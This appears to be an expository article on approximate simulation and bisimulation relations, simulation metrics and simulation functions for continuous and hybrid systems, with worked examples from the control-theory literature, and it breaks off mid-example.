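# Approximate simulation relations and simulation functions for continuous and hybrid systems

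## Transition systems, exact simulation, and why physical models need a tolerance

An approximate simulation relation links two models of a system so that one can match every move of the other while keeping its outputs within a fixed distance of the other's. The control theorists Antoine Girard and George Pappas, then both at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the idea in the mid-2000s for systems described by real numbers, such as positions or temperatures. It lets an engineer draw definite conclusions about a complicated model by reasoning about a simple one. For example, a planner for a mobile robot may treat the robot as a point that can move at any speed up to some limit, although the real machine has mass and its motors respond late. The moving point is the abstract system, and the machine, or a detailed model of it, is the concrete system.

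Computer scientists already used an exact version of this link for programs and communicating processes. The approximate version keeps nearly all of its vocabulary, so this section starts with the exact one.

### Transition systems

A transition system consists of a set Q of states, a set Σ of labels, a collection of labelled moves between states, a set Q⁰ of initial states, a set Y of outputs, and a map h that gives each state q its output h(q). The notation q –σ→ q′ means that the system can move from q to q′ under the label σ. The output, which many papers call the "observation", is what an observer sees of the state and compares between models. Any of these sets may be infinite, so the definition can cover both a computer program and a pendulum.

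*Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, a set of lecture slides (Girard, 2013), includes an example with three states, whose outputs are 0, 1 and 3. The system starts in the state with output 0, moves to the state with output 1, and then moves to the state with output 3. Suppose that the last state also has a move to itself, so that the system never gets stuck, and that every move has the label "step".

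A trajectory is an infinite sequence of moves that starts in an initial state. Its outputs and labels, in order, form an output trajectory, and the language of the system is the set of all its output trajectories. The reachable set is the set of outputs that occur on some trajectory. In the example, the language contains a single sequence, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and the reachable set is {0, 1, 3}. If we add a move from the middle state back to the start, the language becomes infinite, because the system can alternate between 0 and 1 any number of times before it settles at 3, or never settle. The reachable set is still {0, 1, 3}, because the new move allows new sequences of outputs but no new outputs.

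With the extra move, the middle state has two possible successors under the same label, so the system is nondeterministic. The model does not specify which move occurs or assign probabilities to the moves. A deterministic system has one initial state and at most one move for each state and label.

The reachable set matters because of safety verification, the problem that motivated much of this work. An engineer marks some outputs as unsafe, such as a collision or an overheated reactor, and checks whether the system can ever produce one. The system is safe if its reachable set contains no unsafe outputs.

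### Differential equations as transition systems

Models of physical systems usually take the form of differential equations rather than lists of moves. Consider a linear system with a disturbance:

ẋ(t) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),  y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is a vector of n state variables, y is the output, A, B and C are matrices, and u(t) is a disturbance that may take any value in a bounded set U at each instant. Girard and Pappas (2005), in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, turn this equation into a transition system by using durations as labels. The states are the vectors x, and the output of x is Cx. A move x –t→ x′ exists exactly when some disturbance signal with values in U carries the system from x to x′ in time t, that is, when

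x′ = e^(At) x + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s)) B u(s) ds

for some such signal u. The label records how long the move took but not which disturbance acted, so one state and one duration lead to many successors. The disturbance has become nondeterminism.

A one-dimensional example from the same paper has ẋ = −x + u, with u between 0 and 1 and the output equal to x. From x = 0, a transition of duration 1 can end anywhere between 0 and 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. Longer transitions can get closer to 1 but never reach it, so the reachable set is [0, 1). If outputs above 2 are unsafe, this system is safe under every permitted disturbance. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) applies the same construction to differential inclusions, in which each state has a set of permitted velocities. That form also covers nonlinear equations and control systems.

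*Bisimilar control systems* (Pappas, 2003) considers several alternatives to labeling transitions by duration, including labeling them by the input applied during the transition and using a single label that discards time altogether. The choice matters because two systems can match each other's transitions only under equal labels. If the label is the input, both systems must respond alike to the same input, whereas if it is only a duration, each may use whatever input it needs.

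### Exact simulation and bisimulation

Let T₁ and T₂ be transition systems with the same labels and the same set of outputs. A relation R between their states, which is simply a set of pairs (q₁, q₂), is an exact simulation of T₁ by T₂ if two conditions hold for every pair in R:

1. the outputs are equal, h₁(q₁) = h₂(q₂);
2. for every move q₁ –σ→ q₁′ of T₁ there is a move q₂ –σ→ q₂′ of T₂ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is again in R.

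T₂ simulates T₁ if some simulation relation R pairs every initial state of T₁ with an initial state of T₂. R is a bisimulation if, from every pair in R, T₁ can also match every move of T₂ so that the resulting pair is in R. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other.

Condition 2 looks only one move ahead, but it settles the whole future. Each match ends in another pair of R, where the condition applies afresh, so T₂ can accompany any trajectory of T₁ indefinitely with equal outputs. Every output trajectory of T₁ is therefore also one of T₂, and every output that T₁ can reach, T₂ can reach as well:

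T₂ simulates T₁ ⟹ language of T₁ ⊆ language of T₂ ⟹ reachable set of T₁ ⊆ reachable set of T₂

Let T₁ be the complicated system and T₂ the simple one. If T₂ simulates T₁ and T₂ is safe, then T₁ is safe, so we can verify T₁ without computing its reachable set. The converse fails because T₂ may have unsafe trajectories that T₁ lacks. In *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation*, van der Schaft (2004) therefore describes the simple system as a conservative estimate of the complicated one. He also mentions a second use, in which T₂ describes the permitted behaviour and T₁ is the finished design. A simulation then rules out unwanted behaviour in the design. If the two systems are bisimilar, T₁ is also unsafe whenever T₂ is.

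Safety requires only the last inclusion in the chain, but simulation, the stronger property, is easier to check. Girard and Pappas point out that checking whether one language contains another takes a lot of computation for finite systems and is infeasible for most infinite ones, whereas checking a simulation relation on a finite system takes polynomial time.

Language inclusion does not imply simulation. Girard compares two systems that both start at output 0, pass through 1 and end at either 2 or 4. The late-branching system has one state with output 1, which can move to either ending. The early-branching system has two states with output 1, one leading only to 2 and the other only to 4. Their languages are identical, and the late-branching system simulates the early-branching one. But the early-branching system does not simulate the late-branching one, because its first move fixes the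 ending and the late-branching system can then move to the other. Language inclusion allows a match to be chosen with knowledge of the entire future, whereas simulation requires it to be chosen move by move. Simulation is the more natural property for control because a controller operating in real time does not know the future either.

van der Schaft gives a continuous counterpart. In one system a disturbance sets the acceleration of a point, in the other it sets the velocity, and in both the output is the position. If only smooth trajectories count, the two systems produce the same ones. But they are not bisimilar, because a state of the acceleration system already fixes the slope at which the output sets off, while the velocity system can set off at any slope. For deterministic systems the difference disappears, and equal languages imply bisimilarity.

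### Why equality is too much to ask

Requiring outputs to be equal is reasonable when they are symbols, such as "door open", but much less reasonable when they are measured quantities.

Suppose a real system obeys ẋ = −x, but its model obeys ẋ = −1.001x because one parameter is off by 0.1%. Both start at 1, and the output is x. The outputs, e^(−t) and e^(−1.001t), differ at every time after the start, so neither system simulates the other. Yet the model is excellent for practical purposes, since the gap peaks near t = 1 and never reaches 0.0004. Exact simulation fails for this model just as it does for one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

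Other linear systems have the same problem. Van der Schaft proves that, for linear systems without disbturbances but with a common input, a bisimulation relation exists if and only if the two systems have identical transfer matrices C(sI − A)⁻¹B. The transfer matrix is the standard summary of how a linear system turns inputs into outputs. With an input added, the two equations above have transfer functions 1/(s + 1) and 1/(s + 1.001), which differ, so no bisimulation relation exists between them. Almost any error in a coefficient makes the transfer matrices differ, and no one knows the coefficients of a physical system exactly.

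One can keep exact relations by treating the error as an extra disturbance. Let the real system be ẋ₁ = −x₁ + d₁, with d₁ between 0 and 1, and let the model be ẋ₂ = −1.001x₂ + d₂, with both starting at 0. If d₂ has the same bounds as d₁, the model cannot match the real system exactly, since x₁ can come arbitrarily close to 1 while x₂ stays below 0.9991. But if the upper bound on d₂ is raised to 1.001, the choice d₂ = d₁ + 0.001x₁ keeps the two outputs equal forever, so the model simulates the real system exactly. This technique is legitimate, but it gives the model behaviour that the real system does not have, and it requires finding a disturbance large enough to cover every discrepancy. Girard and Pappas observe more generally that exact relations may need additional variables or states to account for errors, which limits how far a system can be compressed.

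Exact relations also leave little room for making the abstract system smaller, which is its purpose. For a deterministic linear system, van der Schaft shows that exact reduction removes only unobservable directions, the parts of the state that never affect the output. A component that shifts the output by one millionth for a few milliseconds has to stay. Similarly, for nonlinear systems, *Bisimilar control affine systems* (2004) shows that bisimilar systems of different dimensions arise only by factoring out certain invariant distributions, which are families of directions that the dynamics preserve. Free inputs allow further reduction if the model happens to have the right structure. Pappas reduces a four-variable linear model exactly to two variables, which works because any effect of the discarded variables on the remaining ones could equally have come from the input.

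The exact theory has no notion of two systems being nearly equivalent. Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden (2006), in *Approximate Reasoning for Real-Time Probabilistic Processes*, illustrate this with a process that starts after a delay of t, and two variants that start after t + ε and t + 2ε. Under exact reasoning, no two of the three are equivalent, and nothing distinguishes the first variant as closer to the original. They add that the times and probabilities in a model are numbers with error estimates, so a theory that depends on their exact values is fragile.

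### Measuring the difference

We need a metric to say that two outputs are nearly equal. A metric on a set is a function d that assigns a distance d(x, y) ≥ 0 to any two points x and y. The distance is zero exactly when the points coincide, it is the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x), and going through a third point never makes it shorter, so d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The usual choice is the straight-line distance between output vectors.

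Comparing whole systems requires something slightly looser than a metric. *Linear and Branching System Metrics* (de Alfaro, Faella and Stoelinga, 2005) drops symmetry and allows distinct points to be at distance zero. It illustrates the first change with travel distance in a city with one-way streets, which depends on the direction of travel, and the second with different colours of equal brightness, which are at distance zero if only brightness is compared. Likewise, simulation between systems has a direction, and two bisimilar systems may have quite different states yet be indistinguishable from outside.

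Girard and Pappas measure the distance between two output trajectories by the largest gap between them at any moment. Many traditional methods for simplifying linear models instead bound the L₂ norm of the error, which adds up the squared error over time. That is the wrong measure for safety, because a trajectory can briefly stray far enough from its counterpart to hit a wall and still have a tiny total error. For the same reason, Girard and Pappas count the start-up phase of a trajectory as fully as its long-run behaviour, and do not assume that the system begins at rest.

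The theory combines two lines of research. In the first, Robin Milner and David Park introduced bisimulation for concurrent processes, and control theorists later extended it to differential equations. They included Haghverdi, Tabuada and Pappas in *Bisimulation Relations for Dynamical and Control Systems* (2003), Pappas in *Bisimilar linear systems* (2004), and van der Schaft. All of this work dealt with exact bisimulation. The second line came from computer scientists who studied probabilistic systems. In *Metrics for labelled Markov processes* (2004), Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues noted that a slight change in transition probabilities makes two equivalent processes inequivalent, so they defined a distance between processes. De Alfaro and colleagues did the same for systems whose states carry numerical values, in work first published in 2004. Between 2005 and 2007, Girard and Pappas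 combined the two lines by replacing "equal outputs" in the definition of simulation with "outputs within ε", where ε is a number that the engineer can compute and report.

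## Approximate simulation relations and the distance between two systems

### The definition

Let T₁ and T₂ be transition systems with the same labels and the same set of outputs, and let d be a metric on the outputs. For a number ε ≥ 0, a relation R between their states is an ε-approximate simulation relation of T₁ by T₂ if two conditions hold for every pair (q₁, q₂) in R:

1. the outputs are close, d(h₁(q₁), h₂(q₂)) ≤ ε;
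2. for every move q₁ –σ→ q₁′ of T₁ there is a move q₂ –σ→ q₂′ of T₂ such that (q₁′, q₂′) is again in R.

T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with precision ε, written T₁ ⪯_ε T₂, if some approximate simulation relation of precision ε pairs every initial state of T₁ with an initial state of T₂. When ε = 0, this is exact simulation. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) gives the definition in this form.

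Only the first condition differs from the exact definition, but the second is harder to meet. R cannot always contain every pair of states whose outputs lie within ε, because some pairs may drift apart later. *Approximate system relationships* (Tabuada, 2009) compares the system ẋ = −x with itself and lets R contain every pair of states at most ε apart. After time t, the states x and x′ have become e^(−t)x and e^(−t)x′. The gap has shrunk, so the new pair is still in R, and R meets both conditions for any ε. The same relation fails for ẋ = x, because the gap grows by a factor of e^t. Any two different states are eventually more than ε apart, so R can contain only pairs of equal states.

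The slightly wrong model from the previous section, ẋ = −1.001x for a real system ẋ = −x, satisfies the approximate definition with ε = 0.0004. The relation pairs the state e^(−t) of the real system with the state e^(−1.001t) of the model, for every t ≥ 0. A move of duration s takes this pair to the pair for time t + s, so condition 2 holds. The gap between the paired states is always below 0.0004, so condition 1 holds. For the model ẋ = −10x, the same construction needs ε ≈ 0.70. Exact simulation rejects both models and so cannot distinguish the small error from the large one, but the precision ε can be used to do so.

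### Trajectories and safety

If T₁ ⪯_ε T₂, then for every trajectory of T₁ there is a trajectory of T₂ with the same labels whose outputs stay within ε of those of the first at every step. The proof is by induction. Let q₁⁰, q₁¹, q₁², … be the states of a trajectory of T₁. By definition, T₂ has an initial state q₂⁰ such that (q₁⁰, q₂⁰) is in R. Suppose that T₂ has followed the first i labels to a state q₂ⁱ with (q₁ⁱ, q₂ⁱ) in R. By condition 2, T₂ can move under the next label of T₁'s trajectory to a state q₂ⁱ⁺¹ with (q₁ⁱ⁺¹, q₂ⁱ⁺¹) in R. Repeating this step gives a trajectory of T₂ whose states are related by R to those of T₁ at every step, and condition 1 keeps each pair of outputs within ε.

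The error does not build up along the trajectory, so the bound remains ε after any number of moves. Getting this bound requires finding a relation R that still contains the pair of states after every move.

The safety result follows directly. For a set S of outputs, let N(S, ε) be the set of all outputs within ε of some point of S. Every output that T₁ can reach has a partner that T₂ can reach, so

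Reach(T₁) ⊆ N(Reach(T₂), ε).

Let U be the set of unsafe outputs. If T₁ could reach a point of U, then T₂ could reach a point within ε of it, which would lie in N(U, ε). So if T₂ never enters N(U, ε), T₁ never enters U. The engineer can therefore enlarge the unsafe set by ε and check only the simple model. If a robot must stay short of a wall at position 2 and ε is 0.1, it is enough for the moving point in the planner's model to stay below 1.9.

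If the simple model enters the enlarged set, the check is inconclusive, as in the exact case. Proving that the complicated system can reach a set requires a relation in the other direction. Tabuada notes that if T₁ reaches a set Z, then T₂ reaches N(Z, ε), so here the complicated system must simulate the simple one.

Girard and Pappas show both outcomes on a deterministic linear system with 100 state variables. Six of its directions are unstable, and they chose the dynamics of the other 94 at random. They first replaced the system with a six-variable model that kept only the unstable directions, and then with a ten-variable model. The six-variable model was too coarse, because its reachable set met the enlarged unsafe set even though the original system was safe. With the ten-variable model, they proved that the system was safe. Computing the reachable set of the original system took 51 seconds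 on their computer, while the ten-variable analysis took about 4 seconds, including computing the error bound. They conclude that the further a system stays from the unsafe set, the more one can simplify it and the easier it is to verify.

### Chains of models

Engineers often simplify a model in stages. Suppose that T₁ ⪯_ε₁ T₂ and T₂ ⪯_ε₂ T₃. Then

T₁ ⪯_(ε₁+ε₂) T₃.

The proof relates q₁ to q₃ whenever q₁ is related to some state q₂ that is related to q₃. The outputs of q₁ and q₃ are then within ε₁ + ε₂ of each other by the triangle inequality. When T₁ moves, T₂ has a matching move, and T₃ has a move that matches T₂'s, so the new states of T₁ and T₃ are again related.

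Precisions add along a chain of approximate simulations, so exact simulation, which has precision 0, is transitive, but approximate simulation at a fixed ε > 0 is not. Take three systems that stay forever at outputs 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Each approximately simulates its neighbour with precision 0.1, but the first and third are 0.2 apart. A chain of ten model changes, each with precision 0.1, guarantees a precision of only 1.0 between the first and last models, and eleven such systems at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0 reach that bound. In other chains the errors partly cancel, and comparing the first and last models directly may then give a much smaller number than the sum. Girard and Pappas point out that transitivity returns if we require only that T₂ approximately simulates T₁ with *some* finite precision, but that condition is too weak to be of much use to an engineer.

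### The simulation metric and approximate bisimulation

If T₁ ⪯_ε T₂ holds for some ε, it holds for every larger one, so the interesting number is the smallest. The simulation metric is

d_S(T₁, T₂) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : T₁ ⪯_ε T₂ },

where "inf" denotes the greatest lower bound, and the value is infinite if no ε works. The rule for chains becomes the triangle inequality, d_S(T₁, T₃) ≤ d_S(T₁, T₂) + d_S(T₂, T₃).

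The simulation metric depends on direction. Girard and Pappas compare the disturbed system from the previous section, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u₁ with u₁ between 0 and 1, to the undisturbed system ẋ₂ = −x₂. Let both start at 0. The undisturbed system stays at 0, and the disturbed one can do the same if u₁ = 0, so d_S(T₂, T₁) = 0. In the other direction, the disturbed system can come arbitrarily close to 1 while the undisturbed one stays at 0, so d_S(T₁, T₂) = 1. A safety proof for the undisturbed system that uses the disturbed one as its model therefore needs no margin, while a proof for the disturbed system that uses the undisturbed one needs a margin of 1.

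An ε-approximate bisimulation is a single relation R that is an ε-approximate simulation in both directions, so from every pair of states in R, each system can match every move of the other. T₁ and T₂ are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if such a relation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other. The bisimulation metric d_B(T₁, T₂) is the infimum of the precisions ε for which this holds, and it is symmetric.

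Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. *Relations among metric transition systems* (Di Benedetto and Pola, 2017) gives a small counterexample, adapted here to the outputs used earlier. The late-branching system goes from 0 to 1 and only then to either 2 or 4. Let the second system be a copy of it with one more state with output 1, which can be reached from the start and leads only to 4. The copy contains the original, so it simulates the original exactly. The original also simulates the copy exactly, since its one middle state can match either middle state of the copy. But if the copy moves to the added state, the original must move to its own middle state, and from there it can go to 2. The copy can then only go to 4, which leaves a gap of 2. The simulation metric is therefore 0 in both directions, while the bisimulation metric is 2, because in a bisimulation the system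 that moves first can change from one step to the next.

### Four distances in order

Girard and Pappas also define distances for the two weaker comparisons, reachable sets and languages. The reachability metric d_R(T₁, T₂) asks how far an output that T₁ can reach may lie from the nearest output that T₂ can reach:

d_R(T₁, T₂) = sup over y₁ in Reach(T₁) of inf over y₂ in Reach(T₂) of d(y₁, y₂),

where "sup" is the least upper bound. The language metric d_L(T₁, T₂) does the same for whole output trajectories, using the largest gap at any step as before, or infinity if the labels differ. The four distances always come in the same order:

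d_R ≤ d_L ≤ d_S ≤ d_B.

The first inequality holds because a partner for a whole trajectory includes a partner for each output on it. The second restates the trajectory theorem, and the third holds because every approximate bisimulation is also an approximate simulation. Each inequality can be strict. The table gives the distances from the first system to the second for three pairs of systems. In these systems, every move is labelled "step" and every final state moves to itself.

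| First system | Second system | d_R | d_L | d_S | d_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 with a return move from 1 to 0 | the same without the return move | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| late-branching | early-branching | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| late-branching | late-branching with the added state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the system with the return move can alternate between 0 and 1 forever while its partner has settled at 3.

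The smallest distance, d_R, would be best for verifying safety because it enlarges the unsafe set the least. But computing it generally requires the reachable set of the complicated system. The larger distances are easier to compute or bound, though they enlarge the unsafe set more than necessary.

Girard and Pappas show that if both systems are deterministic, d_L equals d_S, and the larger of the two directed language distances equals d_B. A deterministic system has at most one response to each sequence of labels, so knowing the future would not improve the match. The reachability metric can still be smaller.

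The meaning of "deterministic" matters here. De Alfaro and colleagues call a system without labels deterministic if the successors of each state all have different outputs. This guarantees that the language and simulation distances agree when outputs are true-or-false values, but not when they are numbers. In their counterexample, each output is a pair of numbers, and both systems start at (0, 0). The first moves to (½, ½) and then to either (0, 1) or (1, 0). The second moves immediately to (0, 1) or (1, 0) and stays there. If distance is measured by the larger of the two coordinate gaps, the language distance from the first to the second is ½ and the simulation distance is 1. The second system's two possible first moves have different outputs, but both are ½ away from (½, ½), and whichever one is chosen, the first system can then move to the other output, which is at distance 1.

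### When the distance is zero

The distance from one system to another can be zero even if the second does not simulate the first exactly, because the metric is an infimum that no relation need attain. De Alfaro and colleagues give an example in which the first system stays at output 0 forever, while the second starts at 0 and then moves to one of infinitely many states with outputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, where it remains. For any ε > 0, the second system can move to a state with output below ε, so the distance from the first to the second is zero. But all these outputs are positive, so the second system does not simulate the first exactly.

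The trouble is that the successors approach a limit that is not among them. Girard and Pappas exclude such cases with a set of conditions that they call regularity:

- the set of initial states is compact (for vectors, this means bounded and including its boundary);
- the output map is continuous;
- under each label, the set of successors is compact and varies continuously with the state;
- the states from which a given label is possible form an open set.

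They also require successors to have compact neighbourhoods, which is always true for vectors of finite length. For regular systems, d_S(T₁, T₂) = 0 if and only if T₂ exactly simulates T₁, and d_B(T₁, T₂) = 0 if and only if the two systems are exactly bisimilar. In outline, the proof takes the largest approximate simulation relation for every ε > 0 and keeps only the pairs that belong to all of them. Compactness ensures that a matching move still exists in the limit. Every finite system is regular. Differential inclusions are also regular if their sets of permitted velocities are compact and convex and vary smoothly enough with the state, the initial set is compact, and the output map is continuous.

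The same difference between "arbitrarily close" and "equal" matters for safety. A system whose output is always 1 is at reachability distance zero from the disturbed system above, whose reachable set is [0, 1). If 1 is the only unsafe output, the disturbed system is safe but the constant system is unsafe. An engineer who knows only the value of the metric should therefore check that the simple model's distance from the unsafe set is always *strictly* greater than that value.

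### Systems built from parts

Large systems usually consist of components, and it is convenient to simplify each component separately. In a synchronous composition T₁ ‖ T₂, both components move at the same time under a shared label, and the output is the pair of their outputs. Suppose that T₁ ⪯_ε₁ T₁′ and T₂ ⪯_ε₂ T₂′, and measure the distance between two output pairs by adding the distances of their components. Then

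T₁ ‖ T₂ ⪯_(ε₁+ε₂) T₁′ ‖ T₂′.

When the original components move together under a label σ, each replacement has a matching move under the same σ, so the replacements can move together too. This argument works because condition 2 requires equal labels. Tabuada's version of the definition does not require them, so it still bounds the reachable set of a single system, but the argument for composed systems would fail.

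Girard and Pappas prove that language, simulation and bisimulation distances carry over to composed systems, and note that the reachability metric does not. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing each alternate between red (0) and green (1) and start on opposite colours, so they are never green together. A model of the second light that starts on the same colour as the first has the same reachable set as the original, {0, 1}, so the reachability distance between them is zero. But when this model replaces the second light in the composed system, both lights are green at every second step.

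Requiring equal labels can also be too strict. If labels are durations, a process that starts after 1 second and another that starts after 1.01 seconds are infinitely far apart, because no move of one has the same label as a move of the other. *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2008) therefore puts a metric on labels as well. Its relation has two tolerances, ε for outputs and another for labels, written λ here. Condition 2 then allows the labels of a move and its match to differ by at most λ. Both tolerances add along a chain of models, and setting λ = 0 gives the earlier definition.

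The bound on the reachable set remains ε however large λ is, because that bound does not depend on when an output occurs. A larger λ can therefore permit a smaller ε. Since λ limits only the timing error of each move, the clocks of the two systems may differ by nλ after n moves. Even with unlimited λ, the two systems must produce matching outputs in the same order. The disturbed system above can rise close to 1 and then fall back almost to 0, whereas ẋ = 1 − x, starting from 0, can only rise. Their reachable sets are identical, but no choice of timing lets the second follow the first with ε much below ½.

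Julius and colleagues extend the result on composed systems in the same way. The output errors add as before. If the original components synchronise when their labels differ by at most κ, and their replacements have label tolerances λ₁ and λ₂, then the replacements must be allowed to synchronise when their labels differ by up to κ + λ₁ + λ₂. For example, if the original components synchronise to within 1 millisecond and the replacements are off by up to 2 and 3 milliseconds, the composed model must accept differences of up to 6 milliseconds. Their intended application is control over digital networks, where delays and rounding make perfect synchronisation unrealistic.

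### Computing the distance

For finite systems the simulation metric can be worked out by repeated comparison. Think of two players. The first moves T₁, the second answers with a move of T₂ under the same label, and the second has to pay the largest output gap that occurs. Let fⁱ(q₁, q₂) be the payment when the game starts at (q₁, q₂), lasts i rounds and both play as well as possible. With no rounds to play, f⁰(q₁, q₂) = d(h₁(q₁), h₂(q₂)). After that,

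fⁱ⁺¹(q₁, q₂) = max { d(h₁(q₁), h₂(q₂)), max over q₁ –σ→ q₁′ of min over q₂ –σ→ q₂′ of fⁱ(q₁′, q₂′) }.

The values never decrease from round to round. Their limit is the branching distance, a name that Girard and Pappas take from de Alfaro and colleagues. For regular systems, the pairs whose branching distance is at most ε form the largest ε-approximate simulation relation. The simulation metric is then the largest branching distance over the initial states of T₁, where the second player matches each one with the initial state of T₂ that makes the distance smallest.

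Take the late-branching system as T₁, with states a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₄, where each subscript is the output. Take the early-branching system as T₂, with states b₀, m, n, b₂ and b₄. Both m and n have output 1, but m leads only to b₂ and n only to b₄. These are the pairs that can occur in play:

| Pair | f⁰ | f¹ | f² | f³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a₂, b₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a₂, b₄) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
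| (a₄, b₂) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (a₄, b₄) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (a₁, m) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (a₁, n) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (a₀, b₀) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The column f⁰ contains only the present output gaps. In the first round, the pair (a₁, m) rises to 2 because the first player can move to a₄ while m leads only to b₂. The pair (a₁, n) also rises to 2, because the first player can move to a₂. The start, (a₀, b₀), remains at 0 in this round because its value depends on the f⁰ values of these two middle pairs. In the second round, both middle pairs have value 2, so the start rises to 2 whichever one the second player chooses. The third round changes nothing, so we can stop. The simulation metric from the late-branching system to the early-branching one is 2.

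When the roles are reversed, the values for (m, a₁), (n, a₁) and (b₀, a₀) stay at 0, because the late-branching system simulates the early-branching one exactly. The bisimulation metric adds a third term to the formula, in which T₂ moves first and T₁ responds.

Girard also compares the late-branching system with the three-state system 0, 1, 3 from the previous section. The three-state system never outputs 2 or 4, the late-branching system's two endings, but the bisimulation distance between the systems is only 1 because 3 is within 1 of both. The early-branching system is at distance 2, even though it has exactly the same language as the late-branching system. The three-state system is therefore the better choice for a model that must follow the late-branching system step by step, despite its slightly wrong outputs.

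De Alfaro and colleagues show that on a finite system the iteration stops after at most as many rounds as there are pairs of states, and that the computation takes polynomial time. Computing the language distance, by contrast, is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. For systems with infinitely many states, including almost all those that come from differential equations, the iteration may never stop. The alternative is to solve the limiting equation directly, with f in place of both fⁱ and fⁱ⁺¹. Girard and Pappas prove that the branching distance is the smallest solution of this equation. Because the equation is often too hard to solve, they replace it with two inequalities, whose solutions, called simulation functions, give upper bounds on the distance.

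## Simulation functions: certifying the distance without computing trajectories

### Two inequalities in place of an equation

In the equation for the branching distance, the value of a pair of states equals the larger of two quantities: the present output gap, and the value that remains after the first system's worst move and the second system's best reply. Girard and Pappas keep both quantities but replace "equals" with "is at least". A simulation function of T₁ by T₂ assigns to every pair of states a number V(q₁, q₂) ≥ 0, possibly infinite, such that

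1. V(q₁, q₂) ≥ d(h₁(q₁), h₂(q₂));
2. V(q₁, q₂) ≥ max over q₁ –σ→ q₁′ of min over q₂ –σ→ q₂′ of V(q₁′, q₂′).

The first condition ensures that V is never smaller than the current distance between the two systems' outputs. The second ensures that T₂ can answer every move of T₁ without increasing V. A bisimulation function also satisfies the second condition with the systems' roles exchanged.

More than one function can satisfy the inequalities for the late-branching and early-branching systems from the previous section. The branching distance, in the last column of their table, satisfies both conditions. The first column, which contains only the present output gaps, fails the second condition because it gives the middle pair (a₁, m) the value 0, although the first system can move from there to a gap of 2. The constant function V = 4 is a valid simulation function, since no two outputs of these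 systems are more than 4 apart, but it is a poor one. Girard and Pappas prove that, for regular systems, the branching distance is the smallest simulation function, so no other gives a tighter bound.

### From a function to a relation and a precision

The level set of V at ε is the set of all pairs of states (q₁, q₂) with V(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε. Girard and Pappas prove that, for every ε ≥ 0, this set is an ε-approximate simulation relation.

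To prove this, suppose V(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε. By condition 1, the outputs are within ε of each other. If T₁ now moves to q₁′, condition 2 guarantees that T₂'s best reply q₂′ satisfies V(q₁′, q₂′) ≤ V(q₁, q₂) ≤ ε, so the new pair is also in the level set. Girard and Pappas require V to have closed level sets and the sets of successors to be compact, which ensures that a best reply exists.

A single function therefore supplies a whole family of relations, one inside another, and the level set at 0 is an exact simulation relation. The initial states determine which level set to use. As with the branching distance, the engineer matches each initial state of T₁ with the best initial state of T₂, which gives

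ε = max over q₁ in Q₁⁰ of min over q₂ in Q₂⁰ of V(q₁, q₂).

Girard and Pappas call this a static game because each player makes only one choice. Later moves don't need to be played out, since V already accounts for them. The value of the game is an upper bound on the simulation metric, so T₁ ⪯_ε T₂. For composed systems, the sum of the components' simulation functions is also a simulation function, consistent with the rule that their precisions add.

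### The differential form

For differential equations, condition 2 still refers to every move of every duration, and checking it directly would mean solving the equations. The derivative of V removes this need. Let the two systems be ẋ₁ = f₁(x₁, u₁) and ẋ₂ = f₂(x₂, u₂), with outputs g₁(x₁) and g₂(x₂), and with u₁ and u₂ in bounded sets U₁ and U₂. Girard and colleagues call a differentiable function V a simulation function if, for every pair of states,

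V(x₁, x₂) ≥ ‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖,

sup over u₁ in U₁ of inf over u₂ in U₂ of [ ∇₁V · f₁(x₁, u₁) + ∇₂V · f₂(x₂, u₂) ] ≤ 0.

Here ∇₁V and ∇₂V are the gradients of V with respect to x₁ and x₂. By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is the rate at which V changes as the two systems move. If the second system can always keep this rate at or below zero, then for every input signal u₁ there is a signal u₂ along which V never rises above its starting value. The inequality involves only the present states and velocities, so checking it doesn't require computing trajectories, and the resulting bound on V holds for all future times and all permitted disturbances.

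Control theorists have long used the same idea to prove stability without solving a system's equations. They use a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy. If it decreases at every state, the system settles down. A simulation function applies this reasoning to the gap between the outputs of two systems.

The condition requires that for every u₁ there is a u₂, so the second system's input may depend on u₁. A robust control Lyapunov function, which engineers use to design controllers that withstand disturbances, requires a single u₂ that works against every u₁, because a real controller usually cannot observe a disturbance before responding to it. Girard and Pappas conclude that simulation functions have to meet a weaker condition. Letting u₂ depend on u₁ is acceptable when comparing two models because both inputs are hypothetical.

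For example, suppose two discrete-time systems can each jump to either 0 or 1 at every step, and let V = |x₁ − x₂|. If the second system chooses after the first, it can copy the first system's choice and V stays at 0. If the second system had to choose first, the first could pick the other value, and V would rise to 1.

For differential equations, the difference is often smaller than Girard and Pappas suggest. The bracketed expression is the sum of a term containing u₁ and a term containing u₂. If each input can vary freely in its own set, the worst u₁ and the best u₂ are the same whichever is chosen first. The order matters if the permitted values of u₂ depend on u₁, as they do for the unstable systems discussed below.

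### A stable example and an unstable one

Let the real system be ẋ₁ = −x₁ + d, where the disturbance d satisfies |d| ≤ 0.1, and let the model be ẋ₂ = −x₂. The outputs are the states themselves. The obvious candidate, V = |x₁ − x₂|, fails. When the two states are equal, V is 0, but a disturbance can push them apart and the model has no input with which to follow. The candidate

V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 0.1)

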